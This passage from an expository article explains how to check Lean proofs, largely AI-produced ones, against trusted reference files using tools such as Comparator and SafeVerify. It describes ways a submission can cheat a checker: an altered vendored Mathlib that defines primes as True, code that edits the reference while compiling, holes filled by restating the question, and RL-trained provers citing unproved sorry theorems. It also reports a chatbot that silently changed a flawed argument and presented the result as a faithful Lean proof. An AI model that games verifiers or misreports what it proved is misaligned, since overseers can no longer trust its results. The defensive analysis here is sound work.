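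The reader has to trust everything the reference imports, directly or indirectly. The Lean Language Reference says that whoever writes the file should either trust all of these imports or check their meaning by hand. Rute would like reference files to import only Mathlib, whose definitions people have carefully reviewed. In December 2025, Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, was still far from this goal. Joseph Myers pointed out that it contained more than 4,000 lines of additional definitions and supporting lemmas. He wanted the generally useful definitions moved into Mathlib, with enough lemmas about each one to show that it means what its author intended.

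The number of extra definitions varies enormously. Lean's leaderboard page for lean-eval asks for problems that need mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of setup. Buzzard gives two examples at the other extreme:

- A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture for Formal Conjectures relies on over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary definitions.
- The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional groups that fit none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

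The Carleson project shows how much an author can reduce the burden of review. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal proof of a difficult theorem on the convergence of Fourier series and of a recent generalization. The project has about 35,600 lines of code, but its members put the statements of the main theorems and every definition they need in a single file of 170 lines. A reader who trusts Mathlib can audit only that file, since Comparator checks that the final theorems match it. About a quarter of the 170 lines are basic definitions that will soon move to Mathlib and be reviewed again there.

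Some theorems need more definitions than others, so 170 lines is not a realistic target for the Hodge conjecture. But collecting the definitions in one place takes little work, and it saves the reader from searching 250,000 lines for the 5,600 important ones.

Reusing Mathlib's definitions also avoids having two versions of the same concept. When ProofNet first appeared, Mathlib had no predicate for perfect sets, so ProofNet stated the condition in terms of closed sets and cluster points. A later version of the benchmark uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. A mathematician would treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent.

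### Settings and storage

Settings at the top of the file can unintentionally change a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off `autoImplicit`, which can turn an undeclared name into a hidden variable. With it off, Lean reports an error when a type name is mistyped, instead of possibly treating the name as an extra variable and compiling the file.

The header is part of the reference too. In the chat thread *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu described his team's check for Seed-Prover, another AI prover. It sometimes rejected legitimate proofs because a standard header with the line `open Classical` had changed the statement, so the two versions were not even definitionally equal. Solvers therefore need the theorem, its exact header, and the versions of Lean and Mathlib its author wrote it for.

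The file must also be kept where the submission can't change it. Lean code can write to disk while it compiles, so a malicious proof could edit the reference before the comparison. The documentation of Lean's *Comparator* therefore assumes that the judge has never compiled the submission, or any other potentially hostile file, in the checking environment. It also assumes that the judge controls or trusts the project's build file and everything the reference imports.

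Alexeev found the first assumption hard to square with how he works, because he compiles a proof many times before finishing it. Rute answered that the author can compile the proof as often as they like if the reference is stored somewhere safe, such as a GitHub repository. For the strictest check, someone else then downloads both files to a fresh machine and compiles the submission only inside Comparator's sandbox. Rute considered the attack beyond current AI systems and almost all Lean users, but that was at the end of 2025, and the precaution takes little enough effort to be worth keeping for any result that matters.

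### A theorem ending in `sorry` or a named proposition

There are two common ways to write the statement itself. Here is the twin prime conjecture in both forms:

```lean
-- a theorem without its proof
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ k : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, k < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime := sorry

-- a named proposition
def TwinPrimes : Prop :=
  ∀ k : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, k < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

Carneiro preferred the second form. The submission builds on the reference file and proves a theorem, say `tp_proof`, and the kernel checks that the type of `tp_proof` is `TwinPrimes`. In Rute's thread on a better checker, Carneiro explained that the submission doesn't have to mention `TwinPrimes`. It can give the statement in full, because the kernel can unfold the definition and check that the two agree.

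The named proposition has advantages beyond needing little new software. The kernel tests definitional equality, so it accepts a statement that reaches the same addition operation through a different instance. The submission also extends the reference's environment, so it cannot simply declare a second `IsPrime` with a different body, as in the earlier twin prime example.

Carneiro objected to `sorry` because a submission could cite the unproved theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a prover trained by reinforcement learning could learn to do this. They recommend `proof_wanted`, a command that checks a statement without adding it to the environment.

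The danger is real for a pipeline that only checks whether a file compiles. It matters much less with an axiom check, because a proof that cites the unfinished theorem depends on `sorryAx`. `proof_wanted` also doesn't suit Comparator, because the reference must contain a theorem with the required name. That theorem may end in `sorry` or any other proof, so an author who already has a proof can include it and avoid `sorry`.

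As Rute pointed out, the named proposition has two drawbacks. Someone has to convert existing problems into that form, and a solver who must also supply a definition has to bundle it with the proof.

For a benchmark with thousands of problems, `sorry` with an axiom check is the practical choice. A named proposition is attractive for a single famous conjecture. Elliot Glazer imagined a website with one text box, where anyone could submit a term of type `RiemannHypothesis` and learn whether it compiled without extra axioms. He thought people had by then scrutinized the definition of `RiemannHypothesis` thoroughly. An author can also combine the two forms by defining `TwinPrimes` and then stating `theorem twin_primes : TwinPrimes := sorry`. Comparator would then also check the body of `TwinPrimes`.

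### Testing the statement

A reviewer can test a formal statement much as a programmer tests code. One test is to try to prove the negation, which takes two lines for Buzzard's version of Fermat:

```lean
example : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 3 (by norm_num) 0 0 0 (by norm_num)
```

If the formal statement can be disproved, either it is wrong or the conjecture is false. For a theorem with hypotheses, the reviewer should also look for an example that satisfies all of them. An early CombiBench problem required that no number smaller than `N` be a period of a certain sequence. Lean could refute that condition immediately, so the hypotheses could never all hold and the theorem was vacuously true.

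Neither test would catch the incorrect formalization of Goldbach, because the formal statement is true and its hypotheses are satisfiable. Trying small cases would catch it, if they include cases that ought to fail. For example, 3 and 3 should not count as a solution for 20, but they satisfy the condition. Karazoupis found the discrepancy at this same target. Trying to prove the statement is also useful. If an open problem can be proved in a few lines of Lean, as Problem 124 was, the statement is probably too weak.

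Definitions need their own tests. A reviewer of `IsPrime` can check that it holds for 2 and 7 and fails for 0, 1 and 9. Proving that `IsPrime n` is equivalent to Mathlib's `n.Prime` shows that the definition is correct for every `n`. For concepts with no counterpart in Mathlib, Becker and colleagues recommend proving basic results about them, ideally ones that determine the definition uniquely.

The project also tested the statement of its general theorem by proving the classical Carleson theorem as a corollary. The general theorem needs many new definitions, but the classical theorem needs only one, for partial Fourier sums. The corollary is some evidence that the general theorem is stated correctly, and the evidence is good because the classical theorem is hard to prove. An easy corollary would be weak evidence, since it might be provable in Lean without the general theorem.

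A successful proof is sometimes evidence that the statement is correct. Buzzard says the strongest evidence for Axiom's version of the classification is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would normally be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But a list that included too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still succeed.

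Tests can't show whether the source is correct or whether a difference between the source and the Lean statement matters. One ProverBench problem has two variables swapped in its original English text, so a faithful translation is false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues fault a ProofNet linear algebra exercise because the Lean version omits the assumption, which they call essential, that a vector space is finite-dimensional. But the result holds for every vector space given the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses. The Lean statement is more general than the textbook's, and someone who knows the mathematics has to decide whether that is acceptable.

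Language models can help with this review but can't yet replace it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, since superseded, on 92 reliably labeled problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A model like this could work as a first screen before human review.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Members of the Lean community then read the results. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one statement without a fatal error.

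The last step is to read the statement with the notation removed. The Lean Language Reference advises anyone in doubt to examine every definition the statement refers to, especially custom notation and type classes. Some external checkers can print the raw term in a way that notation in the source file can't affect.

### Extracting a reference from a submission

Many AI-written proofs arrive without a reference file. Someone could make one afterwards by copying the theorem and its definitions from the submission and leaving out the proof. Software that does this automatically can fall into the easy trap Böving warns about and copy a false instance along with the theorem. The two files then match, and the checker reports success.

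Rute accepted that the reference has to be right but expected that people would often have no better option than extracting it from the development. In the thread on who uses Comparator, he argued that extraction is still valuable because it turns a long development into a short file that a person can inspect. Comparator then confirms that the whole proof matches that file and uses no extra axioms.

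Böving and Rute disagree less than they seem to, since Böving objected to generating the reference automatically and then trusting it, whereas Rute wanted a person to read the result. Extracting the reference from the submission is reasonable if the reviewer treats the extracted file as an untrusted draft and checks it as carefully as any other reference. Without that check, a pass shows only that the submission matches a statement taken from it. The Carleson project's 170-line file does a similar job to an extracted file, although the proof's own authors wrote it and had no reason to mislead.

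Rute also suggested a third option, which avoids copying. The reviewer restates the theorem from the mathematical source, without using the submission's version, and makes this the reference. A new submission then proves the restated theorem, using the original as a lemma. This extra step is usually short if the two statements are equivalent, but it fails if the original was too weak. For example, getting from Karazoupis's theorem to one that ends in `p + q = n` would require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

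This is the best of the three options when the theorem is easy to state. It becomes laborious when the submission includes thousands of lines of its own definitions, because the reviewer has to write independent versions and prove that the two sets agree.

### When the written proof differs from the Lean proof

Bastounis and colleagues raise a broader objection to Lean verification, based on a distinction between two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, someone has already translated the theorem faithfully, and an AI system looks for a Lean proof using a written proof as a guide. In the second, the system must faithfully translate a whole text, including every definition, lemma and argument. They argue that success at the first task gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

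In one example, a chatbot was given a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorization without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof. The loop behind such systems encourages this because it runs until Lean accepts the output and never compares the reasoning with the original.

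The article's main case is OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. A later pressure estimate has a different bound and a different proof in Lean. The article claims only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong.

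These discrepancies do not affect the main theorem if a person has fixed its statement. Bastounis and colleagues grant that the Lean code does tell us that the theorem is correct. They object to the stronger claim that Lean has verified the paper. A reviewer who needs Lemma 8.6 can add it to the reference with the *m* + 4 bound, and a comparison would then reject the *m* + 5 version. The comparison would check only the lemma's statement, so an ordinary referee would still need to check the written argument for it.

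They also argue on theoretical grounds that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and for one of them, pₑ, defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. When there are at least nine unknowns, no program can decide this for every e, even with a device that solves the halting problem. A translator therefore cannot always know whether a faithful translation is possible.

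Lean does not expose the problem either. A natural translation defines nₑ with `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, so no nₑ exists. The definition still gives nₑ = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

The `sInf` example is a useful warning for anyone who writes a reference, but the impossibility result matters less for that task. It concerns a method that must handle every possible text, while a reviewer has one statement to check. The reviewer can require a proof that the set is nonempty before accepting the definition, or add the existence of nₑ to the theorem as a hypothesis. In the paper's example, the reviewer would quickly reject the definition, because it is easy to prove that the set is empty. People face the same limits as programs, so for some statements nobody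 will be able to settle whether the set is empty, and the reviewer can decline to approve those files.

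## Problems that also ask for a definition, an answer or a disproof

For some problems, the author can't write the whole statement in advance. A competition problem may ask for the largest number with some property, a coding task may ask for a function as well as a proof that it works, and a conjecture may turn out to be false. The solver then supplies part of the theorem statement, so a checker can't simply require the two files to match.

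The usual way to write such a problem is to leave a definition open with `sorry` and refer to it in the theorem, as in this example from Lean's documentation of Comparator:

```lean
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

The solver has to choose a number, `large`, and prove that it exceeds 37. An open definition like this is a definition hole. The theorem's tree is the same in both files, since it contains only the name `large`, but the body of `large` has to change. A checker that requires identical bodies will therefore reject every solution, while one that ignores bodies will accept the false twin prime proof, which redefined `IsPrime`.

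In October 2025, Comparator still required identical definition bodies. Joseph Myers asked about such problems in Rute's thread on the new verifier, and Böving replied that the tool would reject them. Checkers that use definitional equality can have trouble too. According to Axiom Math (2026), AXLE's checker used to reject correct answers because it unfolded the open definition while comparing the theorems and found different values on the two sides. A release after mid-July 2026 fixed this.

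### Which definitions the submission may change

*SafeVerify* uses the reference file to determine which definition bodies a submission may change. If a definition there depends on `sorry`, the submission may change its body but not its type. All other definitions must keep their bodies. This suits the coding websites that use the tool, where the reference gives a function's type and specification and the solver writes the function.

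The exception also covers any definition that calls an open one, which can be dangerous:

```lean
def answer : Nat := sorry
def Correct : Prop := answer * answer = 1369
theorem answer_correct : Correct := sorry
```

The author wants the answer 37. But `Correct` calls `answer`, so the submission may change both. It could set `answer` to 0, redefine `Correct` as `True` and prove the theorem with `trivial`. Under the documented rule, SafeVerify would accept this. The documentation suggests avoiding the problem by passing the unknown as an argument:

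```lean
def answer : Nat := sorry
def Correct (a : Nat) : Prop := a * a = 1369
theorem answer_correct : Correct answer := sorry
```

`Correct` no longer depends on `sorry`, so the submission has to keep the definition's body. *OEIS Open* describes the exception as covering only the `sorry` stubs, which is narrower than the documented rule. An author who relied on that description could leave a definition like the original `Correct` unprotected.

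Comparator instead requires the author to list every hole by name in its configuration file. Each listed definition must have the same name, type, universe levels and safety level in both files. A definition can take universe levels as parameters so that it works at every level of the type hierarchy (`Type 0`, `Type 1` and so on). The safety level records whether the definition is marked `unsafe` or `partial`, which exempts it from some of Lean's usual guarantees. The submitted body must also type-check and use only permitted axioms, so the solver can't leave it as `sorry`. If the author lists `answer` but not `Correct`, Comparator treats any change to `Correct` as a mismatch.

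For the first example, the author lists `large` as a hole and `large_lt` as the theorem. The documentation gives this solution:

```lean
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

Comparator correctly accepts it. Any other number above 37 would also work, because the theorem states everything the author wanted from the number. Morrison's test problem for lean-eval, in *def-hole minimal example*, is stricter and requires `foo = 37`, so the solver has no choice of value.

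By the end of April 2026, lean-eval was already using a version of Comparator that supports holes. One lean-eval problem can leave several definitions, instances and theorems open. Problem authors have to name each open instance because the names Lean generates for anonymous instances are not stable. A solver could use an open instance to change the meaning of `+`, as in the false proof of `1 + 0 = 0`, so the required theorems must rule out unwanted meanings.

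### Answers that restate the question

Comparator's documentation also gives an example where the mechanical check is not enough:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The author wants the solver to replace the hole with `True` or `False`. A solver can instead write this:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
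theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := Iff.rfl
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds. The hole has the right name and type, the proof is valid, and Comparator accepts the submission. The documentation therefore says that an additional verifier, possibly a human, must always check such solutions.

Strengthening the theorem doesn't help, because a theorem can restrict which value the solver gives but not how the solver writes it. The author could also require `ChallengeSolution` to equal either `True` or `False`, but one can prove this in Lean's classical logic for every proposition, including `RiemannHypothesis`. Asking for a Boolean value fails too, because `Classical.choice` lets the solver define a Boolean that is `true` exactly when the hypothesis holds.

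The same thing happens with other kinds of answer. *Formal Conjectures* marks the open part of a statement with `answer(sorry)` and prefers the form `P ↔ answer(sorry)` for yes-or-no questions. Its documentation warns that if a problem asks which natural numbers satisfy `P`, a solver can answer with the set `{n : ℕ | P n}`. Judging whether an answer is mathematically meaningful is outside the project's stated scope.

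In a coding task, a solver might define the function by choosing any output that meets the specification, without giving a way to compute it. Lean rejects such a definition unless its author marks it `noncomputable`, which means the function has no executable code. SafeVerify's documentation says this label is hard to detect in compiled files and suggests banning it in the source when computability matters.

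The additional judge's remaining work depends on the form of the answer. For a yes-or-no question, a short program can check that the submitted body is literally `True` or `False`. For a number, the program can require a numeral. Myers pointed out that when an answer has one clear standard form, the reference can contain the answer, and the solver only has to write it in that form. This works for a competition whose organizers know the answer, but not for an open problem.

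Myers gave Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a harder case. It asks for all possible first terms of a certain sequence. One correct answer is every number of the form 6 · 12ᵃ · b, where b has no factor of 2 or 5. Another describes the same numbers by how many times 2, 3 and 5 divide them. A person would accept either, but would reject "all numbers that can start such a sequence". No simple test of the answer's syntax separates the good answers from the bad one.

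Myers suggested that a person could inspect the answer first, then copy it into the reference and run the ordinary comparison. This is sensible because the person judges only the answer, usually a line or two, and the tool checks everything else. The organizers should still decide in advance what counts as an answer. Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematicians also value results that relate a conjecture to a famous open problem. For example, a solver could put the Collatz conjecture in the hole and prove it equivalent to the original question, which might be a major result but wouldn't be the yes or no that the author asked for.

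### Bundling the object with its property

Böving suggested two ways to support holes in October 2025. One was a list of definitions whose bodies the tool need not inspect, which is close to what Comparator now has. The other needed no change to the tool. The author combines the object and the theorem in one definition:

```lean
def large_with_proof : { n : Nat // 37 < n } := sorry
```

A value of this type is a number together with a proof that the number exceeds 37, and the solver can submit `⟨38, by decide⟩`. The type no longer mentions an open definition, so a checker can compare it exactly. However, bundling doesn't prevent the solver from restating the problem as the answer. If the problem asks for a set and a proof that it contains exactly the numbers satisfying `P`, the solver can supply `{n | P n}`.

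It also runs into the trouble with universe levels that Carneiro had mentioned when he defended named propositions. Here is a stripped-down example:

```lean
def size.{u} (α : Type u) : Nat := sorry
theorem size_lift.{u, v} (α : Type u) :
    size (ULift.{v} α) = size α := sorry
```

`ULift` copies a type to a universe level that may be higher, and the theorem requires the copy to have the same `size` as the original. The theorem therefore uses `size` at two levels, which is possible because `size` is a named definition that Lean can use at any level. Inside a bundle, `size` would be one component of a pair. It would have a single level, because a Lean term can't quantify over universe levels, so it couldn't apply to both `α` and the copy. A problem like this needs a separate hole.

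### Disproofs and universe levels

A solver who finds that the reference statement is false has nothing to submit, since the checker accepts only a proof of that statement. Olšák (2026), in *Checking disproofs with comparator*, argued that a refutation should count as an official answer and asked whether Comparator could check one. Böving suggested writing out the reference statement with a "not" in front of it.

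That works for most statements, but not for every statement that is generic over universe levels. Consider this one:

```lean
theorem every_small.{u} : ∀ α : Type u, Small.{0} α := sorry
```

`Small.{0} α` means that `α` is in one-to-one correspondence with some type at level 0. According to the theorem, this holds for every type at every level `u`. It is trivially true at level 0, but the theorem is false because it fails at level 1. The collection of all level-0 types is a level-1 type, and it is too large to correspond to any level-0 type.

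Now put a "not" in front:

```lean
theorem not_every_small.{u} : ¬ ∀ α : Type u, Small.{0} α := sorry
```

This theorem is also generic over `u`, so it means that the original fails at every level. But the original holds at level 0, so this theorem is false too, and a solver can prove neither version. A proper disproof only has to show that the original fails at one level, and the solver should be able to choose which.

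Olšák had considered two workarounds. The first, a metaprogram in the reference file that automatically adds the negated theorem, has this defect. The second adds the original statement as an axiom and asks the solver to prove `False` from it. This handles levels correctly, because the solver can use the axiom at level 1 and derive the contradiction there. But it requires changing both the reference and the submission, and the judge would have to permit the extra axiom.

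James Hanson observed that Comparator lacked a way to check a proof of the statement at universe levels chosen by the solver. He thought this would be easy to add by changing the one line where Comparator requires names, level parameters and types to be identical. Olšák agreed that this would be more precise but saw no strong practical need for it. That seems fair, since a typical conjecture about integers has no universe parameters, so adding `¬` negates it exactly.

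### The dispute over extending Comparator

The larger disagreement was about whether Comparator should recognize disproofs. Eric Wieser proposed a `non_theorem` keyword that would negate a statement automatically, and a separate exit code for Comparator to return when one statement is the negation of the other. Olšák wanted a more general mechanism that would let reference authors write custom checks in Lean, for example that `answer` is a literal number.

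Böving refused both kinds of change. He said he would not accept new options without an exceptionally good reason, because the tool should give a yes-or-no result that everyone understands. If authors could add their own checks, someone could insert a trivial one, and people on social media would say that Lean still had no foolproof way to check a proof. He added that Comparator has a marketing role for Lean as well as a technical one. He said others were welcome to build a more flexible tool from it under a name that didn't resemble Comparator.

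Olšák replied that setting a problem is different from solving it, and that a problem can offer more than one way to succeed without giving the solver any control over the rules. He has a point, since whoever writes the reference could already make the theorem trivial, and readers have to trust or inspect the reference anyway. But readers would also have to inspect a custom check, and metaprograms are harder to read than theorem statements. Böving's position makes sense for a tool whose verdict people cite without reading its configuration. Definition holes already weaken that verdict somewhat, because a pass with a listed hole establishes less than a pass without one.

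### How benchmarks accept disproofs

To accept disproofs, a judge needs only a second reference with the negated statement. *OEIS Open* and FrontierMath Erdős let the solver prove either the conjecture or its negation.

Some of the conjectures that models have resolved were false, so those tasks would have been impossible if the benchmarks had accepted only proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that, across all their attempts, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 Erdős conjectures, two of them by disproof. One of the two was Problem 1, which dates from 1931. In *OEIS Open*, a model found a counterexample, at *n* = 550,172, to a 2013 conjecture by Zhi-Wei Sun about an integer sequence.

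AlphaProof Nexus, the system that first attempted the *OEIS Open* conjectures, instead used a target theorem that stated the conjecture was equivalent to an editable truth value, which the system could set to `True` or `False`. Separate references for the conjecture and its negation are safer because they contain no editable value that the solver could replace with a restatement of the conjecture.

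SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* documents another variant, used in a competition on equations. The contestant decides whether one equation implies another in every magma, a set with a single binary operation. The submission includes a verdict, "true" or "false", and the judge generates the matching goal. For "true", the contestant proves the implication for every magma. For "false", the contestant gives a magma where the first equation holds and the second fails. Both goals refer only to magmas in `Type 0`, so each is the exact negation of the other. The organizers chose this restriction because Lean couldn't resolve an unspecified universe level in the goal's definition. The restriction doesn't change which implications are true. If an implication fails in some magma, the finitely many elements that violate the second equation generate a countable magma where it also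 fails, and `Type 0` contains a copy of that magma.

Questions that ask for a value need more preparation. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. *Formal Conjectures* states it as an equation between this number and `answer(sorry)`, so a solver could give the number's own definition as the answer. Mathematicians know that the value is 5, 6 or 7, provided that the standard axioms of set theory determine it. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each value, which the solver can prove or disprove. Proving any of them settles the problem, but disproving one leaves two candidates. This approach requires a short list of possible answers, which many open problems don't have.

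## Fixing the versions of Lean, Mathlib and other dependencies

The text of a reference file has a definite meaning only together with particular versions of Lean and its libraries. Take this file:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

The statement is a single name, `RiemannHypothesis`, whose whole definition is in Mathlib. If a later version of Mathlib changed that definition, or the definition of the zeta function it uses, the file would state a different theorem even though nobody had edited it. A reference therefore has to fix the versions of its dependencies as well as its text.

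The versions change often. Lean had ten numbered releases between January and mid-November 2026, from 4.27.0 to 4.36.0, and six patch releases, according to the list in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026-11-18)*.

### How the same text changes meaning or stops compiling

A new release can add or remove an instance, so that Lean finds a different instance for the same symbol. It can also change Lean's rules, such as how declared variables become hypotheses, which changed after Lean 4.9.0. The same code can therefore state a theorem with an extra hypothesis under one release and fail to compile under another.

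A definition can also change under the same name. `Decidable` is the type that lets Lean evaluate an `if`. An element of `Decidable p` records whether `p` holds, with a proof. In November 2025, Robson asked in *Definition of Decidable* about a possible plan to rebuild the type as a Boolean with a separate proof that the Boolean is right. That change arrived in Lean 4.35.0, according to *The Footprint Moved*, an article on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by language models. Every statement containing an `if` on a proposition depends on `Decidable`. A mathematician would see no difference in such a statement, but a program that compared it between releases before and after the change would find differences in the definitions it depends on.

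Version upgrades break proofs more often than they change statements. Artificial Wasteland tried its 26 published Lean files under Lean 4.36.0, and two no longer compiled. One had stopped compiling at 4.33.0, when the tactic `split` could no longer break a certain `if` into cases. The other had stopped at 4.35.0 because its proof relied on the old form of `Decidable`. Lean's developers have also been tightening the rules on which definitions tactics may unfold, as release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe, and an old proof may rely on an unfolding that no longer happens.

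A theorem statement can still compile under a different version of Lean or its dependencies but mean something else, which is harder to notice than a proof that stops compiling. According to Lean's documentation of lean-eval, the benchmark supports two Lean releases and requires every problem statement to compile on both, but its automatic tests don't compare what the statements mean under each.

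### The files that fix a version

Three text files in a Lean project determine its versions. Here are the relevant lines for a project on the older Lean 4.17.0, slightly condensed:

```
lean-toolchain       leanprover/lean4:v4.17.0

lakefile.toml        [[require]]
                     name = "mathlib"
                     scope = "leanprover-community"
                     rev = "v4.17.0"

lake-manifest.json   "name": "mathlib",
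                     "inputRev": "v4.17.0",
                     "rev": "5269898d6a51d047931107c8d72d934d8d5d3753"
```

The `lean-toolchain` file names the Lean release. Elan, Lean's toolchain manager, reads the file, installs that release if necessary and runs it. The Lean Language Reference's *Managing Toolchains with Elan* advises naming a specific version here, because the version behind a general channel such as `stable` changes with each release. Artificial Wasteland gave readers 25 recipes for rechecking its files, but 24 of them named no Lean release and so ran with whatever version the reader had installed.

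Relying on the toolchain file carries two risks. First, a user can set an override for a directory, which takes precedence over the file there. Elan stores the override in its own configuration, so it isn't visible in the project, but `elan show` displays the toolchain in use and why it was selected. Second, the part of the file's line before the colon specifies where Elan downloads Lean. The official source is `leanprover/lean4`, but the line can name another, so a judge who uses the submission's toolchain file could end up running a modified copy of Lean.

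The lakefile lists the libraries a project needs and can set options that affect elaboration, such as `autoImplicit`. It doesn't have to give exact versions. Since Lean 4.26.0, it can specify a range, from which `lake update` selects the newest version (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.26.0 (2025-12-13)*). A lakefile written in Lean instead of TOML is also a program, which is another reason not to run one from an untrusted source.

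The manifest records the exact commits. In the example, `inputRev` is the tag the author requested, and `rev` is the commit that Lake, Lean's build tool, found under that tag. A repository's maintainers can move a tag to another commit, but a commit's identifier depends on its contents. The manifest also lists the libraries that Mathlib itself needs, which the lakefile doesn't mention. `lake build` uses the recorded commits. `lake update` selects them again and can change the toolchain file too, so a judge should never run `lake update` as part of a check.

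Two projects that use the same Lean release can still be incompatible. Lean's benchmark lets solvers import a library called Stacks, and both projects have used Lean 4.35.0, but with different Mathlib commits. The import therefore fails the benchmark's compatibility check until someone publishes a matching build.

Whoever writes the reference should also write these three files and publish them with it, and the judge should use the published copies. Solvers need the same versions but should not be able to change them. Lean-eval lets solvers choose from a set of approved configurations, each with its own fixed Mathlib, and its server reads the toolchain file in each submission to select one. The record of the result includes the toolchain and the benchmark commit.

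### A submission with its own copy of Mathlib

Suppose the reference is the twin prime conjecture stated with Mathlib's `Nat.Prime`, and the submission is a complete project with this in its lakefile:

```toml
[[require]]
name = "mathlib"
path = "vendor/mathlib"
```

The folder `vendor/mathlib` holds an altered copy in which the definition of a prime number reads:

```lean
def Nat.Prime (_ : ℕ) : Prop := True
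```

Many of Mathlib's proofs about primes would fail with this definition, but the attacker can delete them, since the false proof doesn't need them. The file with the theorem looks normal because it imports Mathlib, defines nothing and states the conjecture correctly.

Whether a checker detects an altered definition of `Nat.Prime` depends on which copy of Mathlib the reference uses. If the judge copies the reference into the submitted project and compiles both files there, both use the altered definition. The statements and definitions then match, and even Comparator accepts the proof. Comparator's guarantee therefore assumes a trustworthy lakefile.

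The simplest defence is a clean checkout. The judge starts from a fresh copy of their own project and adds only the solver's Lean files, so the submission's lakefile and libraries are never used. This takes almost no effort and stops the attack above.

Even with fixed versions, a malicious submission might alter the compiled Mathlib, because it can run code while it compiles. According to Lean's documentation of Comparator, the sandbox lets a build write to the project's `.lake` directory, where Lake normally keeps downloaded libraries. Comparator has already exported the reference by that point, so a changed definition in the statement would appear as a mismatch. But if the judge reuses the directory for the next submission, the reference and the new proof could both use the altered library. The judge should therefore use a fresh copy each time or make the libraries read-only, as lean-eval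 does when it scores submissions.

A second defence is to compare the compiled library files byte for byte with the official ones. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) did this for Mathlib and its dependencies. The comparison detects any change, even in a lemma unrelated to the statement. It is most useful when the judge receives a project that someone else has compiled. It works only if both builds use the same Lean release and library commits, and only for libraries that have an official build.

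The byte comparison also assumes that the official files are right. Most users download compiled Mathlib files from a shared cache with `lake exe cache get` instead of compiling Mathlib themselves. According to Comparator's documentation, this is acceptable if the judge trusts that nobody has modified the cache to contain different definitions. If the cache contained an altered `Nat.Prime`, the byte comparison would still succeed, and the reference and the submission would match because both would use the altered definition. Replaying Mathlib through the kernel wouldn't reveal the change either, because the altered definition would be valid Lean.

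Compiling every library from source removes the need to trust the cache, but it can take a lot of computing power. In the Xena post, Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. His own machine quickly ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Mathlib is much smaller, so for a competition or a major theorem it is reasonable to build it once on a trusted machine and reuse the result. For everyday checks, the official cache seems good enough.

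The third defence is to compare every constant the statement depends on, as Comparator does. If the reference uses the official Mathlib, Comparator finds the altered `Nat.Prime` wherever the submission got it from. The comparison always includes the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, and it ignores differences that don't affect the statement, so a solver can use additional libraries. SafeVerify takes imports as given and doesn't make this comparison.

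A clean checkout gives the reference a trustworthy library, and the comparison of constants detects a submission that still uses a different one.

### An extra axiom under Lean 4.36.0

In November 2026, Artificial Wasteland found a theorem whose list of axioms changed when nothing in its file had. Apart from the names, the file is this:

```lean
theorem even_eq (n : Nat) (h : (n % 2 == 0) = true) :
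    n % 2 = 0 :=
  beq_iff_eq.mp h

#synth LawfulBEq Nat
#print axioms even_eq
```

In Lean, `a == b` is a computation that returns `true` or `false`, while `a = b` is a proposition. The theorem is that if `==` returns `true` when comparing the remainder with 0, then the remainder equals 0. The lemma `beq_iff_eq` proves this for any type on which the two kinds of equality agree. Applying the lemma here requires a proof that they agree on natural numbers, which Lean looks for as an instance of `LawfulBEq Nat`. The command `#synth` prints the instance Lean finds.

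| Lean release | Instance | Axioms of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
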